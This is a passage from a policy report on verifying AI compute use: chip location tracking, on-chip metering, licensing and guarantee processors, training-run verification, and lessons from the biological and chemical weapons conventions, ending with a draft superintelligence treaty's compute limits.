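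BIS would get results that are independent of the cloud company but not of Nvidia, which earns money from the sale and could face awkward questions if many of its chips went missing. The arrangement is also a voluntary commitment, which Nvidia could drop once Congress loses interest or relax for a large customer. Its main sanction is commercial. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported earlier in November that cloud providers there had to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Being refused that status would matter to a company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but would hardly deter a front company set up for one shipment.

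In the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang said he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling". This is a reasonable argument for a legal requirement, which would also bind Nvidia's competitors.

### Spyware, trust and lost sales

China objected to chip tracking before any American law required it. According to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025), officials in Beijing summoned Nvidia representatives in late July 2025 to discuss American plans for location tracking and alleged security risks in the H20 chip. Nvidia responded publicly that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors (hidden means of access) and argued that building them in would be a bad idea.

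The privacy objection to pings is fairly weak. A ping carries a random number and a signature. It reveals which chip replied and roughly how far away it is, but not the data the chip is processing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that companies, not the government, would have to show that their chips were in approved places. But a broader monitoring product could collect much more, so foreign customers have good reason to ask what any compulsory software sends to the United States.

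Lost sales are a more serious concern, because customers may distrust a tracked chip even if the tracking is harmless. CSIS asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology. If foreign governments lost that trust, some buyers might turn to Huawei. A rapid switch is unlikely because Huawei lags behind Nvidia, but the risk would grow as Chinese chips improved.

Tracking could also help exports. IAPS argues that if sellers can show where their chips are, the United States has less need for bans or licence requirements covering whole countries. A data centre in Malaysia might prefer an automatic check to months of waiting for a licence. This benefit depends on Washington relaxing other rules in return, which the Chip Security Act does not require.

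Foreign buyers may also suspect that location checks are a first step towards remote control. The bill excludes kill switches, but a later Congress could remove that exclusion. In its own paper, IAPS says that regulators might eventually disable or slow down chips whose location they could not confirm. A ping by itself cannot switch anything off, but the key that identifies a chip to a server could also be the basis for a lock, so China's suspicion is not absurd.

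## Limits built into the chip

An on-chip mechanism is a feature of the chip or its firmware that reports, proves or limits what the chip does. Besides answering location checks, it could keep a signed count of operations, help prove how a developer trained a model, or stop the chip when its permission runs out. Regulators would then have some control over a chip after its sale and would not have to rely only on the developer for figures on compute use. Most of these mechanisms exist only as designs.

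### Counting operations

The simplest mechanism is a meter. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory use, power and traffic between chips. Adapting these counters would be the cheapest way to meter compute, but also the weakest against a dishonest owner, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and they are accessible through the chip's firmware.

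A count from one chip reveals little about a model trained on thousands of chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a developer who claims that 80% of a data centre is serving customers when all of it is training one model. To detect this, the meters have to track work across chips without counting any of it twice.

In Petrie and Aarne's design, each chip keeps a list of how many operations each contributing chip has performed, and sends the list along with its data. A single running total could count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 between them. With the list, A has 2,000 on its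 own line and 1,000 on B's, which add up to the correct total. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips routinely exchange.

A developer might still try to pass off one long run as several short ones. To counter this, the design delays unexplained data entering the cluster by, say, three months. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, a run of 10^27 FLOP would need ten stages, and the waits between them would total more than two years. Honest developers could avoid the delay by having an auditor vouch for their data.

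### A licence from issue to expiry

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a signed allowance left. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out a minimal version that measures use in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. One licence would go through these steps:

1. The chip's owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number, and possibly its location and purpose. An email would do, so a data centre with no internet connection can take part.
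2. The regulator approves the request and writes a small file containing the chip's number, a licence number and an allowance of 10^15 clock cycles. It signs the file with a secret key.
3. The owner loads the file onto the chip. The chip checks the signature, checks that the licence is for this chip, and checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
4. The chip records the licence number in memory that the owner cannot easily change, so the same file won't work again. Then it starts computing.
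5. The allowance counts down. At 2 billion cycles a second it lasts 10^15 ÷ (2 × 10^9) = 500,000 seconds, or just under six days.
6. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it does no more work.

The server that went missing on its way to Malaysia would be useless within a week, unless somebody kept getting licences for it by lying to the regulator. Officials could disable it by not renewing its licence, without having to find it, take anyone to court or collect a fine.

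The length of the licence is a compromise. Six-day licences for 100,000 chips would mean about 6.3 million files a year. Software could handle that many, but each chip might run out of room to record the licences it has used. Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits in the right kind of memory. If each licence used up one bit, 100 bits would last 19 months. Longer licences would solve that problem, but a regulator trying to stop a dangerous project would have to wait longer for the current licence to expire. Owners might also stockpile licences, so Petrie suggests requiring proof that a chip has used its old licences before the regulator issues more.

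Intel already sells a product on this principle, in which customers buy licences to unlock processor features. Petrie thought that, at best and with the chipmaker's help, a firmware update could bring offline licensing to existing AI chips within a year, because the H100 appeared to have the necessary security features. Two years later, Ansari still classed hardware-enforced licensing as needing research and development.

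### Limits on the links between chips

A regulator could let each chip run freely but limit how many can work together. Frontier training depends on chips exchanging data very quickly, so slow outside links would hinder it but leave the chips useful for smaller jobs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. In one, the manufacturer assembles chips into a fixed pod, with fast links inside it and slow ones to everything else. In the other, each chip has a cap on how many others it may connect to, and a regulator can raise or lower the cap.

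One proposal, which grew out of a BIS request for comments, would hold traffic outside the pod below 1 gigabyte a second, compared with the 900 gigabytes a second that an H100's fast links carry. The cap could be adjustable if chips encrypted everything they sent and only approved partners got the key. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3% of the chip's computing power.

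Fixed pods are awkward to run because chips in large clusters fail regularly and operators have to replace them. A bigger problem is that developers are learning to train models over slower links. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines linked across continents by ordinary internet connections. Those models are far from the frontier, but a limit designed around today's methods could be out of date by the time the chips reach data centres. Ansari rates link limits inside the chip as speculative, the lowest grade in the survey.

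### A guarantee processor in a sealed box

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, described in a set of reports for ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a small second processor. This guarantee processor would sit between the chip and the outside world and could inspect the instructions and data going in and out.

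Suppose two countries agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The developer's software declares each calculation to the guarantee processor, which repeats a random sample to check that the chip did what the software declared. The processor adds the operations to a running count and encrypts the results so that only approved chips can read them. When training ends, it signs a certificate that training took less than 10^26 FLOP. The other country learns that the developer kept to the limit, but not the exact figure or anything about the model's design. This directly addresses the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms control.

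A FlexHEG might only issue certificates, or it might also block forbidden computations. The owner might have to install a firmware update every three months to keep the chip running, and the chip would accept only updates signed by enough of the parties. The parties could therefore change the rules without replacing the hardware.

The enclosure may be harder to build than the processor. Each AI chip can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so a barrier meant to keep tools out must still let air or liquid through. Technicians also need access to repair faulty machines, and every opening gives someone a chance to tamper with the hardware.

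Even a perfect guarantee processor could not detect every misuse. A model that searches software for security flaws does much the same computation whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues accept this limit and suggest combining FlexHEGs with inspections, whistleblower rewards and ordinary intelligence work.

### Rerunning parts of the training

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check how a developer trained a model without putting a second processor beside every chip. At random moments, the chip's firmware would take a snapshot of the model weights in its memory and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice matches only that exact data. The developer would separately keep a training transcript containing the settings, the data in order, and checkpoints (copies of the whole model saved at intervals).

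Inspectors would later pick some chips, read the stored hashes, and ask for the transcript that accounts for them. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier reruns only sampled segments. It starts from one checkpoint, trains on the listed data, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The match can't be exact, because small hardware errors make even faithful repeats of the same run drift apart. The verification would happen on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so that the developer's data does not leak.

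If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier reruns n of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Segments rerun | 1% false | 5% false | 10% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 96% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The length of the run hardly affects these figures. In a transcript of 10,000 equal segments, rerunning 100 takes about 1% of the original compute and will almost certainly expose a developer who falsified 5% of the segments. Smaller falsifications are much harder to catch. If only one segment in 1,000 is false, rerunning 100 finds a false one only about 10% of the time.

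The table assumes that a rerun always exposes a false segment, which is the weakest part of the scheme. Researchers have shown that fake transcripts can pass earlier versions of the test, and Shavit leaves a provably secure version for future work. If a rerun exposed a false segment only half the time, 30 checks of a transcript that was 5% false would catch a false segment 53% of the time instead of 79%. However, the developer must commit to a transcript before knowing what tests it will face, which gives the verifier an advantage.

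Shavit also estimated that catching any run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month, with 90% probability, would take some 232,000 chip checks a year and 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumed a world stock equal to 30 million H100s, more than the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI counts, so it is not yet out of date. But it also assumed that inspectors knew where all the chips were and that every chip took snapshots. Firmware cannot yet reliably tell AI training from work such as climate modelling, so Shavit would exempt some chips, and the guarantee of detection would cover only the rest.

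### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's April 2026 survey grades twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale. Some get two grades because a simple version is more developed than a secure one.

| Grade | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud companies' usage records, rough power monitoring, site inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
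| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Secure operation meters, proof of training, guarantee processors, built-in off switches |
| Speculative | An idea with no clear route to a product | On-chip link limits, training runs that several governments must sign |

Ansari then matches mechanisms to types of rule. A government regulating companies at home can manage with the mechanisms in the first two rows, because it can order cloud providers to hand over records and cut off customers. A treaty between rivals needs evidence that doesn't depend on either side's goodwill. Ansari puts six mechanisms at the core of such a treaty, including the four examples in the third row. The other two, site inspections and controls on chipmaking supplies, are much closer to being ready.

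These grades are Ansari's own reading of published work, with the more cautious view taken where sources disagreed. Chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have got further in private, but public progress looks slow. A simple FlexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use existed by April 2025, but a year later, according to Ansari, nobody had fabricated the full design or tested it against physical attack.

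The hardware itself may not cost much. Ansari describes another of Petrie's designs, which scatters 10,000 off switches, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, across a chip. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that switches this small could also hold the usual defences against tampering, so the figure may be higher. Petrie and Aarne consider it tolerable for a FlexHEG to add 1% to 2% to the cost of a data centre in normal circumstances, or 5% if the law required it. They think an outside team could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million, at most a tenth of what Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend on embedded evaluation.

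Time is the tighter constraint, because chipmaking may become less concentrated before these controls are widespread. Ansari estimates that the controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and 4 more years to spread through the installed stock. If chipmakers had begun in April 2026, that process would end between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari expects chipmaking to become less concentrated between about 2032 and 2036. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips would take a similar 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace old ones in frontier work. Adding devices to existing machines might take only two to four years, but an owner could more easily separate an added device from the chip.

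### Why a broken seal may be enough

An owner keeps the chip in its own building for years, and no known protection can withstand every attack under those conditions. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best enclosures on the market. Most proposals therefore aim for tamper-evident hardware, meaning that interference leaves a trace even if the hardware doesn't prevent it.

How much protection a chip needs depends on who might attack it. A company that wants to avoid paperwork will mostly try software tricks, and signed firmware can stop many of those. A well-funded criminal group could attack the hardware of some chips, so the chips need a hardened enclosure to make cheating more expensive than complying. A state has laboratories that can open a chip and alter its circuits, but Ansari judges it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips one at a time.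 The greater danger from states is a hidden flaw inserted at the factory, which would be present in every chip. A seal can't protect against that, so the parties would have to monitor production and take sample chips apart.

Seals work by making tampering more likely to be caught. By the same formula used for false segments, if an owner has altered 1% of its chips and inspectors examine 300 at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, provided the damage is visible. This deters tampering only if someone carries out the inspections and the owner fears the result. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who want to stay hidden from those who don't care who knows. A government that has decided to leave a treaty belongs to the second group, so a seal will not stop it. To stop it, the enclosure would have to destroy the chip before anyone could get past the lock.

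A chip that burns out its own circuits when its sensors detect tampering can't be repaired after a false alarm. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would lose about 27 a day if each gave one false alarm every ten years. An inspector can investigate a false alarm from a tamper-evident seal without losing the chip, which is a strong practical reason to prefer seals wherever detection is enough.

### Who controls the off switch

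Whoever issues licences can withhold them from a political enemy as easily as from a smuggler. Petrie and colleagues concede that a worldwide system for controlling compute "would have significant potential for abuse". Ansari adds that the few states that produce chips, above all the United States, would hold this power, and that the IAEA, by contrast, has never been able to switch off a member's reactors remotely.

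The usual reply is to require several governments to sign. This helps, but its effect depends on what the chips do when those governments disagree. Suppose seven governments hold keys and five must agree to act. If chips stop unless five governments renew the licence, any three can shut them all down by refusing. If chips keep running unless five vote to stop them, any three can protect a reckless developer. The first rule is safer against a runaway project and the second against political blackmail, but no choice of numbers fully protects against both. Under either rule, countries without a key would depend on those that have one.

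Designers could also guarantee every owner a minimum that nobody can revoke, such as the right to run chips at reduced speed. Petrie and Aarne warn that if this permanent part had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation. The safest option politically is a chip that only produces certificates. Petrie and colleagues argue that this would give states no new coercive power. That slightly overstates the case, since a government could demand certificates from every developer, which would make surveillance cheaper. But it could not turn off anyone's data centre. For a first agreement between countries that distrust each other, certificates look like the better choice.

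### One flaw in every chip

If millions of chips have the same lock, one mistake can affect all of them. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could license any chip they liked. A flaw in one firmware release could leave every chip running it open to attack. An error in the licensing system could also halt honest companies' work around the world.

Petrie proposes having several regulators sign each licence, so that one stolen key is not enough to issue one, and paying outsiders to find flaws. Each licence could also specify the oldest firmware allowed, which would push owners to install fixes. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design for anyone to examine, and perhaps using three processors from different manufacturers that vote on each decision. These measures reduce the risk, but no determined state with much to gain has yet tried to defeat them. It would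 be sensible to use the chips only for certificates for some years before letting them block anything.

### Older chips and better algorithms

Every chip sold before the change would stay outside the system unless its owner could update it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the ungoverned share will fall as new chips spread. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had the mechanism, today's chips would provide a quarter of the total computing power after 20 months and about 6% after 40.

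A small share of chips can still provide a lot of compute. By Shavit's figures, about 4,000 H100s running at full speed for a year could train a model with 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold in California's law. That many chips is 0.02% of the total Epoch AI counts. Older chips would soon be too few to compete at the frontier, but for years there would be enough of them to exceed a limit fixed at today's level. A rule meant to slow the leaders could still work despite these chips, but a permanent ban on models above a certain size would also require governments to find and register them.

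Better algorithms make the problem worse. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 6 × 10^24 in four years, which is below even the EU's threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes lowering the limit whenever a model matches an earlier one's test results with less compute. This is technically easy if the chips can be updated. But each reduction brings more universities and ordinary businesses under the rule, and it does not affect the old chips, which can train more capable models as algorithms improve. On-chip limits could therefore hold back the largest projects for some years, while the capability anyone can reach without a licence keeps rising.

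## Two weapons bans, one with inspectors and one without

The on-chip mechanisms that a treaty would need most are years away, and no AI treaty has yet tested how rival states behave under inspection. The closest historical comparison is between two treaties that each ban a whole class of weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, while the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an organisation of about 500 people to implement it.

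### A ban without inspectors

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. The ban depends on purpose, since Article I covers microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective use. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and outsiders may be unable to tell which it is doing.

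A government that suspects a breach can consult the other side or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, as the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) explains. The Soviet Union could have vetoed any such investigation of itself. Governments also agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. The treaty has 189 parties, but they have submitted at most 113 reports in a year, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit, and no inspectors check them.

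### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. From about 1973 it built a network of institutes, known as Biopreparat, that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later estimated that more than 60,000 people worked on biological weapons at the programme's height. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) dates its main growth to 1970–1990, almost entirely after the signing.

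The best early clue was an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that interviewed families in the city and mapped where the victims had been. The team's 1994 study in *Science* found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Meselson needed access to the city to settle the question, and he didn't get it until more than a decade after the outbreak.

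Defectors exposed the rest, among them Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute and described the network after fleeing to Britain in 1989. British and American leaders raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, and their experts visited several sites in 1991, where their Soviet hosts denied any offensive work. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia then agreed to further visits, but these stopped within a few years and never included the main military laboratories. Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that Western governments never got clear evidence that the programme had closed.

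Both the chance of getting caught and the sanction in the deterrence condition were very low. A defector revealed the scale of the breach only after about 16 years, and the governments that learned of it chose quiet diplomacy because they wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on other issues.

Inspections might also have weakened the Soviet motive for building biological weapons. Alibek wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States was hiding a programme, and changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991. If Soviet leaders shared that belief, they were in something like a trust dilemma, and visits in the 1970s could have reassured them. But this is one man's recollection, and the leaders may have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did.

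### Why the inspection protocol collapsed

Talks on a protocol to add inspections began in 1995. By spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a complete draft. Under it, governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, received occasional visits, and accepted investigations of suspected breaches.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no rewording would save it. The American delegation argued that visits would not catch a determined cheat, because the same equipment can make both vaccines and weapons, and that they would expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Supporters replied that visits would be useful even if they could not prove innocence, because they would make cheating riskier and more expensive. Both arguments have force, but American companies and laboratories had the most secrets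 to lose. The dispute illustrates the conflict between monitoring and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

The protocol faced other obstacles besides Washington. Several developing countries wanted it to loosen export controls on biological equipment, which Western governments refused. The talks also ran by consensus, so one refusal could end them. CBW Events (2025), which reports on the convention's meetings, notes that without this rule the group could have carried on, as some delegates wanted.

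The same rule still holds the convention back. A meeting planned for three days in December 2025 ended on the first day, after the parties could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025).

A separate working group has been trying since 2023 to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by late August delegates had provisionally or informally agreed 93.5% of its text. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States had questioned the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification. The Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned that without agreement at the last session, scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, "the whole process risks imploding". Even an agreement would not establish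 inspections, because the verification text mostly settles what a further working group would discuss.

### How chemical inspections work

The chemical convention took effect in 1997. Each government must declare any chemical weapons it has, the factories that made them, and civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above certain quantities. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the declared plants, usually with a few days' notice. They compare equipment and records with the declaration and sometimes take samples.

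For weapons, the inspectors count the stock, seal it, and watch the owner destroy it. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it held by Russia and the United States. The treaty's original deadline was 2007, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. By then, OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile.

Declared sites are the easy part. For undeclared ones, the treaty provides a challenge inspection, which any party can request against any other:

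1. The accuser names a site and explains its suspicion to the OPCW.
2. The Executive Council, a body of 41 governments, has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority. The accused government has no right to refuse.
3. The accused gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands.
4. The team must reach the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing and get inside within 108.
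5. The host may cover sensitive equipment or limit which rooms the team enters, but must then make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in some other way.

The voting rule makes this procedure much stronger than anything in the biological convention, because one government can start an inspection and 31 must vote to stop it. But the accused government may have five days' warning before inspectors enter. That is too little time to dismantle a nerve agent factory without leaving residues, though a small biological laboratory could be cleaned completely.

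### Syria, Russia and the inspection nobody requested

Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed. OPCW staff found traces of agents that Syria had not declared, and by late 2024 they had raised 26 problems with the declaration and resolved only seven. Meanwhile, OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian government forces had used sarin and chlorine in several attacks.

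In this case verification worked better than punishment. Inspectors established that Syria's declaration was false while Bashar al-Assad was still in power. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, which did him little harm, and Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council. (Scholars disagree about whether treaties need punishment to work at all.) A full accounting was not possible until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The OPCW then reported that inspectors might need to visit more than 100 sites beyond the 26 Syria had declared.

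Russia's record shows the other limit of a system built on declarations. Inspectors verified that Russia had destroyed its declared stock, but they could not verify that it had declared everything. Just over five months after Russia destroyed the last of that stock, someone used a Novichok nerve agent to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it.

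No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, against Syria, Russia or anyone else. An accuser might have to reveal how it knew about a site, and if inspectors found nothing, the accused could claim vindication and retaliate with a request of its own. Governments have used less confrontational methods instead, such as asking the OPCW to analyse samples from Salisbury. The procedure may still have deterred some cheating, but after almost thirty years without a request, a violator has good reason to doubt that one will come. Ayres and Braithwaite saw the same problem in regulators whose only powers are too drastic to use.

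### What inspectors cost

The table compares the two conventions with the IAEA's nuclear safeguards, which check that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons.

| | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Implementation Support Unit | OPCW | IAEA |
| Staff | 4 | About 500 | About 2,500, including 350 inspectors |
| Annual budget | Just over $2.1 million | €82.9 million (2026) | €442.1 million (2026) |
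| Verification | None | €33.2 million | €171.4 million |
| Activity | No inspections | 210 industry inspections planned for 2026 | Over 3,000 field activities in 2024 |

The budget for the biological weapons ban comes from an introductory guide, *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022), and the figures for the chemical weapons ban come from the OPCW's budget decision (2025). The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) gives the nuclear budget, IAEA figures for 2024 cover field activities, and heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives the nuclear staff figure.

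These are small sums for governments. The IAEA spends about as much on verification in 190 states as Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend on embedded evaluation in an average year.

Funding is also insecure because the inspected governments provide it. In November 2025, 32 OPCW members were behind on their payments. The OPCW cut its industry inspections for 2026 from 241 to 210 under a frozen budget, and India objected in *Agenda 10(e): Administrative and Financial Matters* that it could have kept all 241 for the same money. Roughly 5,000 industrial sites worldwide are open to inspection, so 210 visits would reach about 4% of them in a year, although the riskiest plants are visited more often. The IAEA's members froze its budget too, cutting €51 million from the agency's proposal for 2026 and 2027.

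In December 2024 the United States proposed a biological weapons organisation at about half the OPCW's cost. According to CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024), the proposal would have required "familiarization visits" to biodefence sites and high-security laboratories, possibly in place of routine verification visits. That was a large change from the American position in 2001, but less than two years later American delegates were questioning whether any arrangement should be binding.

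### How much the inspectors explain

Having inspectors does not fully explain how well each treaty has worked. Since 1975 no state has openly used biological weapons in war, and they have spread less widely than many people feared. CBW Events gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit. Chemical weapons, however, killed people in Syria while it was a member of the OPCW.

The weapons themselves explain part of this. When Richard Nixon ended the American biological programme in 1969, his advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Biological weapons act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side. Governments accepted a ban without inspectors partly because they thought they were giving up little. They were more cautious about chemical weapons, which armies had used on a large scale, and took another two decades to agree on a ban they could check.

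Chemical weapons are also easier to inspect for than biological ones. A chemical arsenal runs to thousands of tonnes and needs factories, precursors and storage bunkers, while a biological programme can restart from a vial in a freezer. Governments may therefore have created an inspectorate for chemical weapons because inspection was easy, and gone without one for biological weapons because it was hard. If so, ease of inspection would account for part of the difference in results.

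Timing may matter most. The Soviet Union broke the biological convention during the Cold War. By the time the chemical convention opened for signature, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Washington and Moscow had already agreed to destroy most of their ageing stocks. The convention's inspectors have never had to restrain two superpowers that both badly wanted chemical weapons.

The clearest contribution of inspectors was proof of destruction. Russia and the United States took decades to destroy their chemical stocks, and each could see throughout that the other was doing the same. They might have disarmed without inspectors. But no comparable evidence exists for the Soviet biological programme, and more than thirty years after Yeltsin's admission, nobody outside Russia can be sure how completely it ended.

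### What carries over to AI chips

AI chips, like chemical weapons, are countable and hard to hide in large numbers, which helps inspectors. Draft AI treaties therefore borrow declarations and inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

It is harder to check what the chips are doing, and here the biological convention is the better guide. Nearly all uses of an AI chip are lawful, just as nearly all fermenters make something harmless. Satellites could photograph the buildings at Sverdlovsk but not the work inside them, and the same is true of data centres. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme relies on special hardware in data centres and a jointly checked facility that can examine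 evidence without revealing secrets. If it worked, it would answer the objection that defeated the biological protocol. They deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites, so their conclusion does not depend on violators needing one very large building.

A finished model is more like a seed culture than a stockpile because it is easy to copy and hide. With five days' warning, a developer could not hide 100,000 chips but could easily move or delete a model, and guards searching vehicles at the gate would not detect the transfer. Inspectors would need records made during training, such as signed operation counts or stored hashes. Destroying a nerve agent also removes its threat, whereas shutting down a data centre does not affect a model that has already been moved elsewhere.

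An AI treaty would probably require states to give up more than either weapons ban did, which is the least encouraging difference. Governments signed the biological convention thinking the weapons were of little use, and the chemical convention when the largest owners were ready to scrap theirs. They expect advanced AI to bring economic growth as well as military power, so the gain from cheating is probably larger than it was for either weapon. To deter violators, an AI inspectorate would need a better chance of catching them or a heavier sanction. A treaty that limited only the most dangerous training runs would require states to give up less, since they could keep their chips and use them for nearly everything else.

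## A proposed treaty to place AI chips under inspection

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the most complete draft of an AI treaty, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. It would require states to give up far more than their largest training runs. Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, who all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, wrote it to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. They define artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the coalition.

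### How much training the draft allows

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Under 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |

The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so nobody could train a model of that size again. Developers could keep running their existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous, and to leave a safety margin in case algorithms improve.

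Before starting a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to show officials its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so a company in California would need a Chinese official's signature to train even a modest model. The code could use only techniques on an approved list.

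That room would not last long. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers. The draft therefore also bans research into better AI chips, more efficient training, and ways to spread training over scattered sites.

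To check the research ban, foreign officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and serve as auditors inside some organisations. This is at least conceivable because the leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff. But Scher and colleagues concede that work on a different kind of AI might involve only a few people with ordinary computers, which would be about as hard to police as a biological weapons programme.

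### Gathering the chips

Any linked group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a facility declared to the treaty's technical body. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of small clusters would have to move them into bigger sites and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Governments would look for the biggest clusters first. The table compares the timetable for finding clusters of each size with the time such a cluster would need to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP if it ran at half its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

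| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Deadline for finding it | Time it needs to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Two years | Two years |

On this schedule, inspectors would be watching each cluster by about the time it could finish a forbidden run. The schedule is optimistic because it assumes governments will have found most large sites before the treaty begins, and because the treaty text gives them only 120 days to gather every cluster, even though the appendix allows two years to find the small ones.

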